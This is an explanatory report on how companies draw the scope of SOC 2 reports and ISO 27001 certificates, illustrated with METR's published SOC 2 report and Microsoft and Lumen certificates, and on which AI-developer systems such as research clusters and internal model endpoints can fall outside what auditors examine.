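# How companies choose the scope of SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates, and what that leaves unaudited at AI developers

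## What SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates are

Technology companies usually offer customers SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates as outside evidence about their security. A SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report is an accountant's report on a service company's controls over security and up to four other matters. The accountant follows the rules of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), a professional body. An ISO 27001 certificate is an audit firm's statement that a company manages information security as the international standard ISO/IEC 27001 requires. In both, a control is any rule, procedure or technical measure that lowers a risk, such as a rule that an engineer needs a manager's approval before opening customer data.

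Under both schemes the company decides which of its systems the auditor examines.

### SOC 2 examinations

A company commissions and pays for its own SOC 2 report, usually because a customer has asked for one. *SOC2* (2025), a guide from the accounting firm KPMG, points out that businesses remain accountable to their own boards and regulators for the data they hand to a cloud provider or payroll processor. They therefore want evidence about the provider's controls. Many companies seek a report simply because a contract with a business partner requires one, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*. Only a firm of certified public accountants can perform the examination.

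The auditor's client is thus the company under examination, and the profession relies on independence rules and peer review to keep the work honest. Some of its members now doubt that these are enough. Dozens of software vendors sell tools that automatically collect evidence from a company's systems, and some promise results in weeks or hours. The vendors cannot sign reports, so some refer clients to networks of accounting firms that can. Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, told the Journal of Accountancy that any five reports from such a firm look the same apart from the client's logo. The AICPA is looking into anonymous allegations about one compliance vendor, according to a notice on its *System and Organization Controls* page.

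The usual readers of a SOC 2 report are customers, prospective customers, business partners and regulators. The AICPA's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* restricts the report to people who already know something about the system, how it interacts with other parties, and the risks to it. Members of the public do not qualify, and companies generally release the full report only under a confidentiality agreement.

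The fuller version of the report has three parts. Management writes a system description, which explains what the auditor examined and how it works. Management also signs an assertion that the description is accurate and that the controls work. The auditor then gives an opinion on those claims and lists the tests used to reach it, with their results.

The auditor judges the controls against the trust services criteria, the AICPA's list of outcomes that controls should achieve. Many of these criteria contain the phrase "to meet the entity's objectives". The AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) explains that in a SOC 2 examination, these objectives are the company's service commitments and the system requirements that go with them. Service commitments are what the company has promised customers in contracts,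 service level agreements or public statements. Under each criterion, the AICPA also lists "points of focus", which suggest what a good control might look like, but nobody has to assess every one. Two companies can therefore satisfy the same criterion with quite different controls, and a company that has promised customers less needs to show less to satisfy it.

A SOC 2 examination ends in an opinion partly because the accountant works under attestation standards, the professional rules for examining a claim that someone else has made. Control Institute's glossary entry *Attestation Standards* describes the result as the accountant's view of particular controls over a particular period, with no guarantee that security problems are absent. The criteria also leave room for judgment. They set no fixed list of controls for a company to pass or fail, so the auditor has to decide whether the company's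 controls are good enough to meet the promises it has made. The Journal of Accountancy notes that the word "compliance", which is common in vendors' advertising, never appears in a SOC 2 examination.

#### Type 1, Type 2 and SOC 3

A Type 1 report covers the design of controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period. This period is at least three months and usually six to twelve, according to arc42's *SOC 2*, an entry on a software-quality reference site.

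For a Type 1 report dated June 30, the auditor checks whether the rule requiring a manager's approval was in place that day and whether it would keep the wrong people out if everyone followed it. For a Type 2 report covering the year to June 30, the auditor might also sample the engineers who gained access during that year and look for the approval in each case. Only the Type 2 work can reveal that managers approved every request without reading it, or that the rule lapsed in March. Companies new to SOC 2 often start with a Type 1 report and move to Type 2 later, according to KPMG.

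A SOC 3 report is the public version of a SOC 2 report. It gives the auditor's opinion on whether the controls operated effectively but leaves out the detailed tests and results. The AICPA's *Illustrative SOC 3® Report* (2023), a model for accountants to adapt, includes management's assertion, the principal service commitments and a description of the boundaries of the system. An outsider without access to the SOC 2 report can therefore sometimes learn from the SOC 3 report what the examination covered.

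#### The five categories

The trust services criteria fall into five categories:

- **Security:** the company protects information and systems against unauthorized access, unauthorized disclosure and damage.
- **Availability:** systems are up and usable as the company's objectives require. The category sets no minimum level of performance.
- **Processing integrity:** the system's processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorized.
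- **Confidentiality:** the company protects information that it has designated as confidential, which can include trade secrets and other intellectual property.
- **Privacy:** the company collects, uses, keeps, discloses and disposes of personal information in line with its objectives.

In the usual account, which arc42 gives, only the security category is compulsory. The AICPA text lets an auditor report on any category alone, but the effect is nearly the same, because every category uses a shared set of "common criteria" that are also the complete criteria for security. An auditor who reported only on availability would still have to apply them. The common criteria include those on logical and physical access, which cover how a company grants, limits and removes access to its systems. Questions about what staff can access fall mainly under these.

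The confidentiality category matters to an AI developer because a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make the model work, are among the industry's clearest examples of a trade secret. The category covers them only if the company treats them as confidential information within the system that the auditor examines.

The AICPA is revising these rules, but reports now in circulation are based on the existing ones. *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) reported in October that the institute would take comments on new trust services criteria until January 15, 2027. A proposal to update the description criteria, which govern what a system description must contain, followed in November (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). KPMG predicts in *The future of SOC reporting*, a notice for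 a training session, that the new trust services criteria will give more attention to AI.

### ISO 27001 certification

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission jointly maintain ISO/IEC 27001, a standard that sets requirements for an information security management system (ISMS). An ISMS consists of the policies, risk assessments, controls and reviews a company uses to handle risks to its information. It is more a way of working than a piece of software. Managers identify risks, decide what to do about each, check whether the measures work and correct those that don't. According to ISO's summary of the standard, certification is voluntary, and companies often seek it to reassure customers, partners and regulators. *ISO/IEC 27001*, a guide on the specialist site ISO27001security, cites a survey figure of nearly 50,000 organizations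 with valid certificates in 2023.

ISO does not certify companies itself. A company chooses a certification body, usually a private firm, which audits the ISMS and issues the certificate under its own name and logo, according to ISO's *How to become a certification body*. *What Is the Difference Between ISO Certification Body and ISO Accreditation Body?*, a guide by the vendor CertBetter, notes that these firms charge fees and compete for clients. The company under audit is again the paying customer. An accreditation body, normally a national one, can check whether the certification body works to international standards. ISO advises companies to look for this accreditation, but it is optional, and a firm without it is not necessarily disreputable.

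The audit ends in a certificate because the standard consists of requirements that a management system either meets or does not. ISO defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. The auditor checks, among many other things, that the company has defined the scope of its ISMS, assessed its risks, decided how to treat them, run internal audits and corrected the faults it found. ISO27001security lists fourteen kinds of document that the standard requires. Auditors check that these exist and are fit for purpose, and may look at the paperwork for a sample of individual security controls.

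A reader therefore learns less about any one control from an ISO 27001 certificate than from a SOC 2 Type 2 report, which lists the auditor's tests and their results. The certificate establishes that the company has a conforming ISMS, but not that its information is secure. ISO27001security warns anyone who depends heavily on a supplier's security not to put too much faith in the certificate alone.

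#### Annex A

The controls themselves appear in Annex A, a reference list at the back of the standard. The current edition, published in October 2022, has 93 of them, down from 114 in the edition of 2013, mostly because the drafters merged overlapping entries. They come in four groups, with the counts that Drata, a vendor of compliance software, gives and a few of the titles that ANSI's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison*, from the American National Standards Institute, lists:

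| Group | Controls | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Organizational | 37 | Access control, access rights, segregation of duties, threat intelligence |
| People | 8 | Screening, security training, remote working |
| Physical | 14 | Storage media |
| Technological | 34 | Privileged access rights, user endpoint devices |

Controls on staff access fall into more than one group. The general rules on who may have access are organizational controls, while control over privileged accounts, which can change a system or read everything on it, is technological.

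Companies use Annex A to check that they haven't overlooked a necessary control, but they don't have to adopt every control in it. Its description changed from a comprehensive list in the 2013 edition to, according to ANSI, a list of possible controls in the 2022 edition. Management selects the controls needed to address the company's risks and can add controls from other sources. It records the selection in a statement of applicability, where it must justify leaving out any Annex A control.

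### Four environments at an AI developer

An AI developer runs several kinds of computer system, and a single model passes through most of them from training to release.

Engineers first train the model on a **research cluster**, the computers the developer uses to train and experiment with models. Copies of the weights accumulate there during training. Once the model is usable, staff and internal software send it requests through an **internal model endpoint**, an interface that may serve models no customer has seen. Researchers meanwhile write **experimental tooling**, software for research, evaluation or prototyping, such as a script that puts thousands of test questions to the model or a trial version of a coding agent. If the company releases the model, customers reach it through the **production service**, such as a chat application or a paid programming interface.

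These environments overlap in practice. An experimental script may call an internal endpoint that runs on the research cluster, and one login system may control access to all these environments and the production service.

Outsiders care about staff access to research clusters, internal endpoints and experimental tools because a developer's most capable models usually appear there first. An insider, or an intruder with an insider's password, could use a powerful model there without leaving a record that anyone reviews. Customers of the production service, by comparison, generally use accounts that the company can monitor for misuse.

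### What the company chooses

A SOC 2 examination generally covers a system that provides services to customers. The AICPA's separate SOC for Cybersecurity examination generally covers an entire organization's security program and produces a report that anyone may read. A company that commissions a SOC 2 report has therefore chosen the narrower examination, and must then make further choices. According to KPMG, management has to make most of them before it engages an auditor. A company that wants an ISO 27001 certificate faces similar choices.

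| Choice | SOC 2 report | ISO 27001 certificate |
|---|---|---|
| System or unit | The services to examine and the system behind them | The activities, services, units and sites inside the ISMS |
| Criteria or controls | The trust services categories, and the controls that meet their criteria | The controls that management considers necessary |
| Suppliers | Whether to include a supplier's controls or carve them out | How the ISMS governs outside services that bear on it |
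| Period | A date for Type 1, a period for Type 2 | Little choice: a certificate normally runs for three years |

AI developers often rent their computers from cloud companies, and a developer can choose to carve such a supplier out of its SOC 2 report. The examination then leaves out the supplier's controls, while the system description states that the developer relies on them. A developer that carves out its cloud provider gives customers no evidence about the locks on the data center, so they have to get the provider's own report for that.

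The choice of period can matter as much as the choice of system. If a developer opens a new internal endpoint in November, a Type 2 report covering the year that ended in September won't include any tests of it, even if the scope is otherwise broad.

These decisions are independent, so a short description of an audit is easy to misread. "SOC 2 Type 2, all five categories" specifies the type of report and the criteria, but not whether the auditor examined everything the company runs or a single product.

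## How a company sets the system boundary in a SOC 2 report

Most companies keep their system descriptions confidential, but Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) has published its whole SOC 2 report. METR is a nonprofit with about 30 staff that works with AI developers and studies whether AI systems could cause catastrophes by acting autonomously. Its *System and Organization Controls Report* is a Type 1 report as of August 1, 2025. The auditor, Insight Assurance, issued it on December 16, 2025. METR doesn't train frontier models or sell access to them, so its choices are a poor guide to those of a large developer. However, its report lets readers follow each step of setting a system boundary.

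### From the choice of service to the auditor's opinion

Management starts by picking the service that the report will cover. According to the AICPA, an accountant can apply the trust services criteria to a whole organization, a division, a single function or one type of information. METR, for example, picked its Production Inspect Action Platform, where it runs automated tests of AI models using Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. METR operates the platform only internally, which is unusual because a SOC 2 report normally covers a service for outside customers. The report's likely audience is the AI developers that give METR confidential information about unreleased models.

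Next, management states its service commitments, the promises against which the auditor will judge the controls. The AICPA distinguishes baseline commitments, which a company makes to every customer, from commitments to individual customers, which may require extra controls. Management also states the system requirements, which describe how the system must function for the company to keep its promises. According to *How is SOC 2 audit scope determined?*, a short guide from the Secure Controls Framework, which publishes a catalog of security controls, these commitments and the systems that deliver the service determine the scope.

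METR lists six security commitments: limiting users to the information their roles require, detecting intrusions, looking for vulnerabilities, handling incidents, encrypting customer data, and retaining and disposing of data. The commitment on vulnerabilities includes penetration tests (authorized attempts to break in), but only for the production environment.

Such wording affects what an auditor has reason to examine. An AI developer that promises to protect the data customers send to its API needs to include the API and the databases behind it in the system boundary. The promise doesn't require the developer to include a cluster where researchers train new models, unless customer data ends up there.

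Management then lists the five components that deliver the service. METR's infrastructure consists mostly of products from Amazon Web Services (AWS), such as rented servers, storage and databases. Its software includes GitHub for source code and Auth0 for logins. The people range from the chief executive to the researchers who use the platform. METR sorts its data into four classes. One is sensitive data from collaborators, which includes the performance, identity and even existence of unreleased models. The procedures include how staff gain and lose access and how they change the software.

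Management needs a rule for where these lists stop. METR includes only what is necessary for the service and supports it directly. If an AI developer applied the same rule to its programming interface, it could argue that its research cluster supports the interface only indirectly, because customers' requests never reach the cluster. A critic could reply that without the cluster there would be no model to serve. The rule doesn't settle the matter, so the first draft of the boundary depends on how management interprets "directly".

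Management also has practical reasons to keep the boundary narrow. The audit firm Crowe says in its guide *Upgrading and refining your SOC 2 report* that the examination often takes significant time and resources. The Secure Controls Framework advises companies to settle the scope before the audit begins, because adding components midway causes delays and raises the cost. Crowe encourages companies to revisit their scope to make their reports more useful to readers, but the company pays for any expansion.

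A company chooses its trust services categories separately from the system boundary. METR chose only security. The confidentiality category, whose criteria cover identifying, protecting and disposing of confidential information, would have suited an organization that keeps other companies' secrets. The security criteria still cover who can access that information on the platform.

Finally, management signs an assertion. METR's management confirmed, "to the best of our knowledge and belief", that the description followed the AICPA's description criteria and that the controls were suitably designed. Insight Assurance then gave a favorable opinion on both claims, but no opinion on whether METR should have chosen a larger system. In its letter, the auditor states that METR is responsible for selecting the trust services criteria, identifying the risks and ensuring that the description is complete.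 It also warns that a description written for a broad readership may omit aspects of the system that an individual reader considers important. Management sets the boundary first, and the auditor can then refuse the engagement or qualify its opinion.

### What the nine description criteria require

Management prepares the system description using the nine criteria in the AICPA's *2018 SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2025), known as DC section 200, and the auditor evaluates the description against them. When the criteria were new, the accounting firm Plante Moran (2019) singled out the disclosures of principal service commitments and system incidents, which earlier rules had not required.

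| Criterion | What the company must disclose | METR's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| DC 1 | The types of service it provides | Automated evaluation of AI models |
| DC 2 | Its principal service commitments and system requirements | Six security commitments |
| DC 3 | The infrastructure, software, people, data and procedures that provide the service | Lists of AWS products, software, staff roles, data classes and procedures |
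| DC 4 | Incidents that resulted from ineffective controls or caused a significant failure to meet commitments | No significant incidents since August 1, 2025 |
| DC 5 | The applicable trust services criteria and the controls that address them | The security criteria, with controls under each |
| DC 6 | Controls that customers must operate if the company is to meet its commitments | None needed |
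| DC 7 | Suppliers' services and controls on which the company relies | AWS hosting, carved out |
| DC 8 | Any applicable criterion that is not relevant to the system, and why | None declared irrelevant; physical access left to AWS |
| DC 9 | Significant changes to the system during the period, in a Type 2 report | Not required for Type 1, though METR mentions a later change |

None of the nine criteria requires a company to list the systems it left out. DC 7 requires disclosure when the company relies on a supplier that the auditor did not examine. DC 8 requires an explanation when the company excludes one of the trust services criteria. The AICPA gives the example of a company that does not collect personal information directly from individuals, so the privacy criterion on collection does not apply to it. Neither rule covers a system that the company owns but does not count as part of the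 service.

The description still has to be complete in another sense. Linford & Co, an audit firm, lists completeness among the attributes of the criteria, so that a description does not omit relevant factors that may be significant. If METR had left out the database that holds its evaluation records, a reader could fairly have called the description incomplete, because the platform depends on that database. But this test starts from the service that management has picked, so it catches a missing part of the evaluation platform more easily than a separate system the platform doesn't need.

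The boundary also affects what a company has to disclose about security failures, because DC 4 concerns incidents in the system. If an intruder copied an unreleased model from a research cluster that a developer had left outside the boundary, the developer might not have to mention the theft in its SOC 2 report, unless the same break-in caused it to break its promises to the service's customers. Similarly, a new internal endpoint outside the boundary would not normally be a change to the system under DC 9.

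METR named developer sandboxes and non-production accounts as out of scope, which the nine criteria don't strictly require. Another company could draw the same boundary without mentioning its sandboxes, so a reader can't assume the auditor examined everything just because a report lists no exclusions.

In 2022, the AICPA revised the guidance that accompanies the criteria, and METR's report follows that version. The accounting firm KSM notes that the revision clarified certain disclosure requirements without changing the criteria. EY cautioned in *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) that companies might still have to change what they disclose.

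### The controls of suppliers and customers

Few companies run every part of a service themselves. The AICPA calls a supplier a subservice organization if the company cannot meet the trust services criteria without that supplier's controls. Management chooses between two methods of dealing with a subservice organization.

Under the inclusive method, management adds the supplier's relevant controls to the description, and the auditor examines them too. The supplier has to cooperate and provide its own assertion, which a large cloud company has little reason to do for one of its many customers. Under the carve-out method, management describes only the supplier's service and the types of controls it assumes the supplier operates, which the AICPA calls complementary subservice organization controls.

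METR carved AWS out of its report and listed two controls that it relies on AWS to perform: physically protecting the data centers and destroying old equipment that held production data. METR lists no control of its own under the criterion on physical access, which it leaves entirely to AWS. The auditor's favorable opinion on the design of METR's controls holds only if AWS performs the two listed controls. METR says it reviews AWS's own SOC 2 report every year.

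METR lists only two complementary controls, both physical, which is few for this platform. METR also uses AWS to manage permissions, run databases and distribute work among servers. A fault in any of those services could weaken METR's security, but METR lists no complementary controls for them. A customer who wants evidence about them would have to look in AWS's report.

Management decides which suppliers count as subservice organizations. METR counts only AWS as one and lists Auth0, which handles identity and access, as software. *Boundaries of the system*, a guide from the audit firm Sensiba, points out that authentication tools and databases behind a service can also create vulnerabilities, and recommends that customers consider them when assessing a vendor's risk. METR has general controls over vendors, such as written agreements and annual reviews of the critical ones, but these concern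 how METR manages its suppliers and give little direct evidence about the suppliers' own security.

A company may also assume that its customers operate certain controls, known as complementary user entity controls. For example, a cloud service might rely on each customer to delete the accounts of employees who leave. If a customer doesn't, a former employee could still log in even though the provider's controls work as designed. METR states that its controls do not depend on any controls operated by users.

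Readers can spot a carve-out more easily than the exclusion of a company's own system, because the company has to disclose what it assumes about the supplier. Suppose an AI developer rents both its production servers and its research cluster from the same cloud provider. If the research cluster lies outside the boundary, the developer doesn't need to mention the provider's controls over it, because the service the auditor examined doesn't depend on them. The report could name the cloud provider as carved out without revealing that the research cluster exists.

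### Staff access on each side of METR's boundary

METR sets out its scope near the start of the description. The platform consists of interfaces that require a login, machines that run the evaluations, stores for logs and results, a web viewer, and Middleman, a service that passes requests to AI models. The supporting systems in scope are alerting, the management of secrets such as passwords and keys, and the build pipelines that automatically test and install new code. METR excludes "developer sandboxes and non-production accounts".

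The following table applies this boundary to some typical activities.

| Staff activity | Side of the boundary | Main controls METR lists |
|---|---|---|
| Submitting an evaluation or calling a model through Middleman | Inside | Individual login, access by job role, quarterly access reviews |
| Reading stored logs and results | Inside | The same, with encryption for stores of sensitive customer data |
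| Changing production code through the build pipeline | Inside | Approval by someone other than the person making the change, with a permanent record |
| Managing the platform's encryption keys | Inside | Administrative access for authorized staff only |
| Trying out code in a developer sandbox | Outside | Company-wide controls only |
| Working in a non-production account | Outside | Company-wide controls only |

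Middleman is a kind of internal model endpoint, since METR's evaluation software reaches models through it. METR also controls which roles can use which tiers of models. Its report shows that SOC 2 can cover internal endpoints and research software if an organization's management includes them in its definition of the system.

Including the build pipeline is also important. Anyone who can change what the pipeline installs can change the production platform without logging in to it, so leaving the pipeline out would leave a way around the access controls unaudited. METR requires a second person to approve each change.

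In Section 4 of the report, which lists the controls under each criterion, METR limits many of the access controls to production systems or "in-scope" components. Quarterly access reviews and the rules on passwords, authentication and access by job role apply to in-scope components. METR's operations staff have three days to remove a departing employee's access to all in-scope systems. Other controls apply to employees regardless of which systems they use. METR runs background checks on new hires, requires them to sign confidentiality agreements and gives them security training within 30 days. It also manages staff devices centrally.

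An engineer working in a sandbox has therefore probably passed a background check, but a reader can't tell from the report how METR decides who may use the sandbox or whether anyone reviews that access. METR may well apply the same rules there, but the auditor had no reason to check.

One of the security criteria, CC6.6, deals with threats from outside the system boundary, so it applies to the connection between an excluded sandbox and the platform. METR keeps development and testing logically separate from production, uses firewalls and requires staff to connect through a private network. These measures should stop someone in a sandbox from straying into the platform. They would do much less to stop an authorized researcher from copying a developer's confidential results out of the platform and into a sandbox. METR's policy on confidential data would still apply to the researcher, but the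 quarterly access reviews that the auditor considered would not cover the copy.

Because this is a Type 1 report, Section 4 contains no tests or results. The report shows that METR planned quarterly access reviews and that the auditor found the plan suitable, but not whether anyone carried one out. Some of the wording also looks like standard text. For instance, METR commits to deleting confidential data "when customers leave the service", although it operates the platform only internally. METR therefore may not have considered every use of "in-scope" carefully. The sentence that excludes sandboxes is better evidence of a deliberate choice because it names particular systems.

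The examination date also matters. METR disclosed that after August 1 its main internal service changed from Vivaria, another evaluation platform, to Inspect Action. By the time Insight Assurance issued its report, more than four months after the examination date, METR's researchers were relying on Inspect Action more heavily than when the auditor judged its controls.

### The AICPA's 2026 drafts

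The AICPA's proposed trust services criteria would change how auditors judge controls. *The Proposed 2027 SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a summary for the compliance vendor Secureframe, counts 50 criteria, down from the current 61. The common criteria would fall from 33 to 20, while availability and confidentiality would each gain one. The logical and physical access criteria would fall from eight to six.

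The draft would add points of focus on AI to existing criteria rather than create a separate category for AI. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) lists topics including AI governance, monitoring of models, prompt manipulation (writing inputs that make a model misbehave), data poisoning (planting harmful examples in a model's training data) and the management of training data. Fitzgerald cites a count in which 17 of the 50 criteria contain AI language, including one on access controls that mentions AI tools the company has not approved. As with other points of focus, a company would not have to satisfy each one. The AICPA is still working on guidance for applying the criteria to AI components.

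The draft would also give vendor management its own series of criteria. The current criteria include one on vendor risk but group it with business disruption. One new point of focus covers how a company assesses subservice organizations, and another covers third-party components, a term broad enough to include AI models and programming interfaces. An auditor would have clearer grounds to ask METR, for example, how it evaluates the outside models its platform uses.

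If the AICPA approves the criteria, they will apply to engagements that begin on or after December 31, 2027, although companies may adopt them earlier. Most reports that customers receive before 2028 will therefore still follow the 2017 criteria.

Neither Umesh nor Fitzgerald describes any change in who draws the system boundary. An auditor would apply the points of focus on AI to the system that management has defined. An AI developer might have to explain how it manages training data within its production service, such as customer conversations kept for later training. But if its research cluster stayed outside the boundary, the new point of focus would not by itself bring the cluster's training runs into the examination.

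A duty to list exclusions would fit better in the description criteria, which the AICPA is revising in a separate draft. In a summary published six days before O'Bannon's report on that draft, Fitzgerald only advises companies to review their system descriptions once the details are available. It remains unclear whether the draft would make companies name the systems they leave out or change management's role in drawing the boundary.

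## How a company sets the scope of an ISO 27001 certificate

Management also sets the boundary for an ISO 27001 certificate, and it can start from a product, a department, a building or the entire company. This gives it more freedom than SOC 2, where the boundary starts from a service and the company's promises to its customers. The rules take up about a page of the standard, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022). Clauses 4.1 to 4.3 list what management must consider but set no minimum for what the scope must include.

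### From clause 4.1 to a written scope

Under clause 4.1, management identifies the external and internal issues that are relevant to the company's purpose and affect whether its ISMS can work. For an AI developer, an external issue might be that foreign intelligence services want its model weights. An internal one might be that researchers are used to open access to the training cluster. The clause gives no examples, so two developers in the same position could write quite different lists.

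Clause 4.2 concerns interested parties, such as customers, regulators and investors. Management decides which parties are relevant, what they require (which can include laws and contracts), and which of those requirements it will address through the ISMS. That last decision gives management a good deal of discretion. A developer could accept that a government wants it to protect unreleased models, but address that requirement through a separate research security program that no certification body audits.

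Under clause 4.3, management sets the boundary of the scope. It has to consider internal and external issues, the requirements of interested parties, and the "interfaces and dependencies" between the company's activities and those of other organizations. *Interfaces and dependencies* (Leal, 2018) describes an interface as the point where the inside of the scope meets the outside. A dependency exists when an activity inside the scope needs something from outside. If a developer rents its servers, its API depends on the cloud company, and the login page for the rented machines is one of the interfaces.

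Clause 4.3 uses the verb "consider", so an auditor can ask whether management thought about the research cluster, but the clause does not oblige management to include it. Separate rules require the certification body to check the scope.

Management must then put the scope in writing, but doesn't have to publish it. Under the standard, companies must make their security policy available to interested parties "as appropriate", but the clause on scope has no such requirement.

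The later steps depend on this boundary. Under clause 6.1.2, management assesses risks to "information within the scope" of the ISMS, and it then selects controls to treat those risks. If a research cluster and everything on it are out of scope, the standard does not require management to assess the risk of theft there or to choose a control against it.

A company with a narrow scope still has to meet every requirement in clauses 4 to 10, including internal audits and regular reviews by top management. Those reviews must consider changes in the company's circumstances and in what interested parties want. A developer whose models have become much more attractive to thieves should therefore discuss this at its next review, but management can still leave the scope unchanged.

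### A whole company, a department or a product

The consultancy High Table gives two sample scopes. The small one covers the development and support of one cloud-based customer portal, with its infrastructure at headquarters. The large one covers all the IT systems, staff, buildings and business processes behind everything the company offers. Either can lead to an ISO 27001 certificate.

Management can choose sites just as freely. According to the audit firm Coalfire, a company doesn't have to include its headquarters, and one whose employees all work remotely can still get a certificate.

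Some scopes are lists of departments. The public register of BSI, a British certification body, has an entry for Microsoft Limited, Microsoft's UK subsidiary. Its scope lists business units and functions, including "Azure Cloud & AI" and "Human Resources". In context, "Azure Cloud & AI" looks more like the name of a unit in the British subsidiary than a certification of Microsoft's AI systems, and the entry doesn't describe what the unit does.

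A company can also hold several certificates with different scopes, as Microsoft does. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 27001:2022 overview* describes one for its cloud platform Azure, the business software Dynamics 365 and some other services. Azure DevOps, a set of tools for programmers, has its own certificate, and customers who use Office 365 have to consult separate documents. Microsoft does have ISO 27001 certification, but a customer learns little from that without knowing which certificate covers the product in question.

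The software vendor ISMS.online believes that the certification industry is moving toward scopes that cover the whole organization, and that powerful customers generally expect them, but it gives no figures for either claim.

### How to read the sentence on a certificate

A company's scope document can run to many pages, but its certificate summarizes the scope in a sentence or two, sometimes with lists of services and sites attached. The summary may include the services, the activities behind them (such as "development" or "operations"), and the version of the statement of applicability.

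The audit firm Schellman issued both certificates compared below. Microsoft directs customers to its Service Trust Portal for the Azure certificate, but Osotspa, a Thai drinks company, also has a copy of Schellman's *Certificate of Registration* (2024) on its website. That certificate expired in June 2026. The marketing company Milestone lists a newer Azure certificate from 2025 on its support site, *Knowledge base*, so Microsoft's current scope may differ. The telecommunications company Lumen publishes its own *Certificate of Registration* from Schellman, which dates from September 2026 and also covers a related privacy standard.

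| Part of the certificate | Microsoft, 2024 | Lumen, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | The certification "covers" the ISMS | The certification "is limited to" the ISMS |
| Services | "Microsoft Azure, Dynamics 365, and other Online Services", with a 14-page list | Managed services, colocation (space for customers' own machines), private networks, edge computing and managed security |
| Activities | "development, operations, and infrastructure" | None in the sentence |
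| Sites | Headquarters, data centers and smaller network sites, mostly by city | Mostly individual buildings, with the function of each |
| Statement of applicability | Version 2024.01 | Version 20.0, dated April 2026 |

In both sentences, the certification applies to an ISMS "supporting" the services. Schellman certified how Microsoft manages security for Azure, not Azure as a product. Under a similar condition in Lumen's certificate, the company may not label its products or services as certified.

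Lumen's "limited to" means that other parts of the company are outside the scope. Microsoft's "other Online Services" sounds open-ended, but the list that follows narrows it considerably. For example, the list includes Azure OpenAI Service in Azure's public cloud but not in its government cloud. The final entry, "Supporting Infrastructure and Platform Services", is too vague for a reader to tell which internal systems it includes.

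Words for activities, such as "development", can make a certificate's scope ambiguous. Microsoft's certificate covers the listed services "including their development". The word "their" limits development to those services, so a research project that hasn't yet become a service would probably fall outside the scope. At an AI developer, "development of the API" could mean writing the software that handles customers' requests, or it could also include training the model that answers them. A customer who cares about the model's weights should ask which the company means.

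A certificate can mention development without showing how many developers are in scope. BSI's certificate for Microsoft 365, the company's suite of office software, covers the management of an ISMS as well as "development, operations, and protection of personally identifiable information". *Assessment Report* (Read, 2025), an account of BSI's annual audit, puts the number of people in scope at 26 across all locations. The audit also found that Microsoft receives daily security scans from more than two million machines and other assets in this environment. Twenty-six people could hardly develop and operate all of that, so they are probably the staff who run the ISMS. The auditors nevertheless concluded that the scope was still appropriate.

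A certificate's list of sites can be more precise than its scope statement. Lumen's lists two facilities in Albany, New York, the one on Airline Drive for colocation and the one on Pearl Street for edge computing. Its offices in Singapore and Tokyo are in scope for functions that include human resources and procurement. Microsoft's list usually gives only a city for each data center. If an AI developer listed only cities, and ran its API and its research cluster in the same one, a reader couldn't tell whether the cluster was in scope.

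The version number of the statement of applicability identifies the set of controls to which the certificate refers. Schellman (2023) used nearly the same description of Azure in a related privacy certificate, with version 2023.01 of the statement. Microsoft could have changed its controls between the two certificates without any change to the wording except the version number. Neither certificate includes the statement, so a customer has to ask Microsoft for it and check that the version matches.

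### When a certified service depends on an outside department

Most services depend on departments outside the certificate's scope. Customers sign in to Microsoft 365 through Azure Active Directory, Microsoft's identity service, which Read describes as "not in scope of this certification as a service". Azure also controls the data centers that house Microsoft 365's systems, so Microsoft 365 staff have no access to those data centers.

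A customer can fill these particular gaps with the 2024 Azure certificate, which lists both the data centers and the identity service under its new name, Microsoft Entra ID. But an AI developer may have no certificate that covers its research division.

Clause 4.3 refers to activities that "other organizations" perform, which leaves some doubt about whether it covers a company's own departments outside the scope. In practice, companies can treat such a department much like a supplier. In *ISMS interfaces and dependencies*, an exchange on the forum of the consultancy Advisera, one user planned to list human resources as an internal provider alongside outside vendors. The reply was that the standard requires companies only to consider interfaces and dependencies when they define the scope, and they need not document them.

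Other parts of the standard create firmer duties. If a department outside the scope could expose information within it, management has to include that risk in its assessment. The standard also requires a company to control any externally provided process relevant to the ISMS. One of the reference controls in Annex A calls for rules on transferring information "within the organization" as well as to outsiders. A certified team might therefore sign an internal agreement with the department, much as it would sign a contract with a supplier, and check each year that the department has kept to it.

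The auditor can ask to see the agreement and the results of those checks. These are evidence of how the certified team handles the relationship, but the department itself remains uncertified and may have poor access controls that nobody from the certification body has seen.

EU aviation regulators ask for more when an organization's corporate IT department is outside the structure they approved. According to *Some or all of our ISMS activities are provided by our corporate IT services*, from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), the organization must treat the department as a contractor, document the risks at the interface, and arrange for the regulator to oversee it. ISO 27001 has no equivalent oversight requirement, so a certification body can't rely on the standard to get access to a department that management has left out of scope.

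### A research team that hands over a model

Suppose an AI developer's certificate covers "the development and operation of the API". The scope includes the product team that runs the API but not the research team, which trains models on a separate cluster. The research team sends the weights of each finished model to the product team, which installs them on the production servers.

The product team has to manage this handover. It could accept models only from certain researchers and only over an encrypted connection. It could also compare checksums, short codes calculated from a file, to confirm that nobody altered the weights on the way. An auditor could ask for the transfer records of the last three models.

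A checksum wouldn't reveal tampering during training, because the research team would send the altered model with a matching checksum. The product team still has to consider this risk, since the altered model would run in a service within the scope. It can test the model before release and ask the research team to limit who may change the training code. The auditor can confirm that the product team made this request, but would have to look outside the scope to find out whether the research team complied.

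Theft is harder to deal with because, after the handover, the research cluster and the production servers may hold identical copies of the weights. An insider could steal the copy on the cluster without touching any system that the auditor examined.

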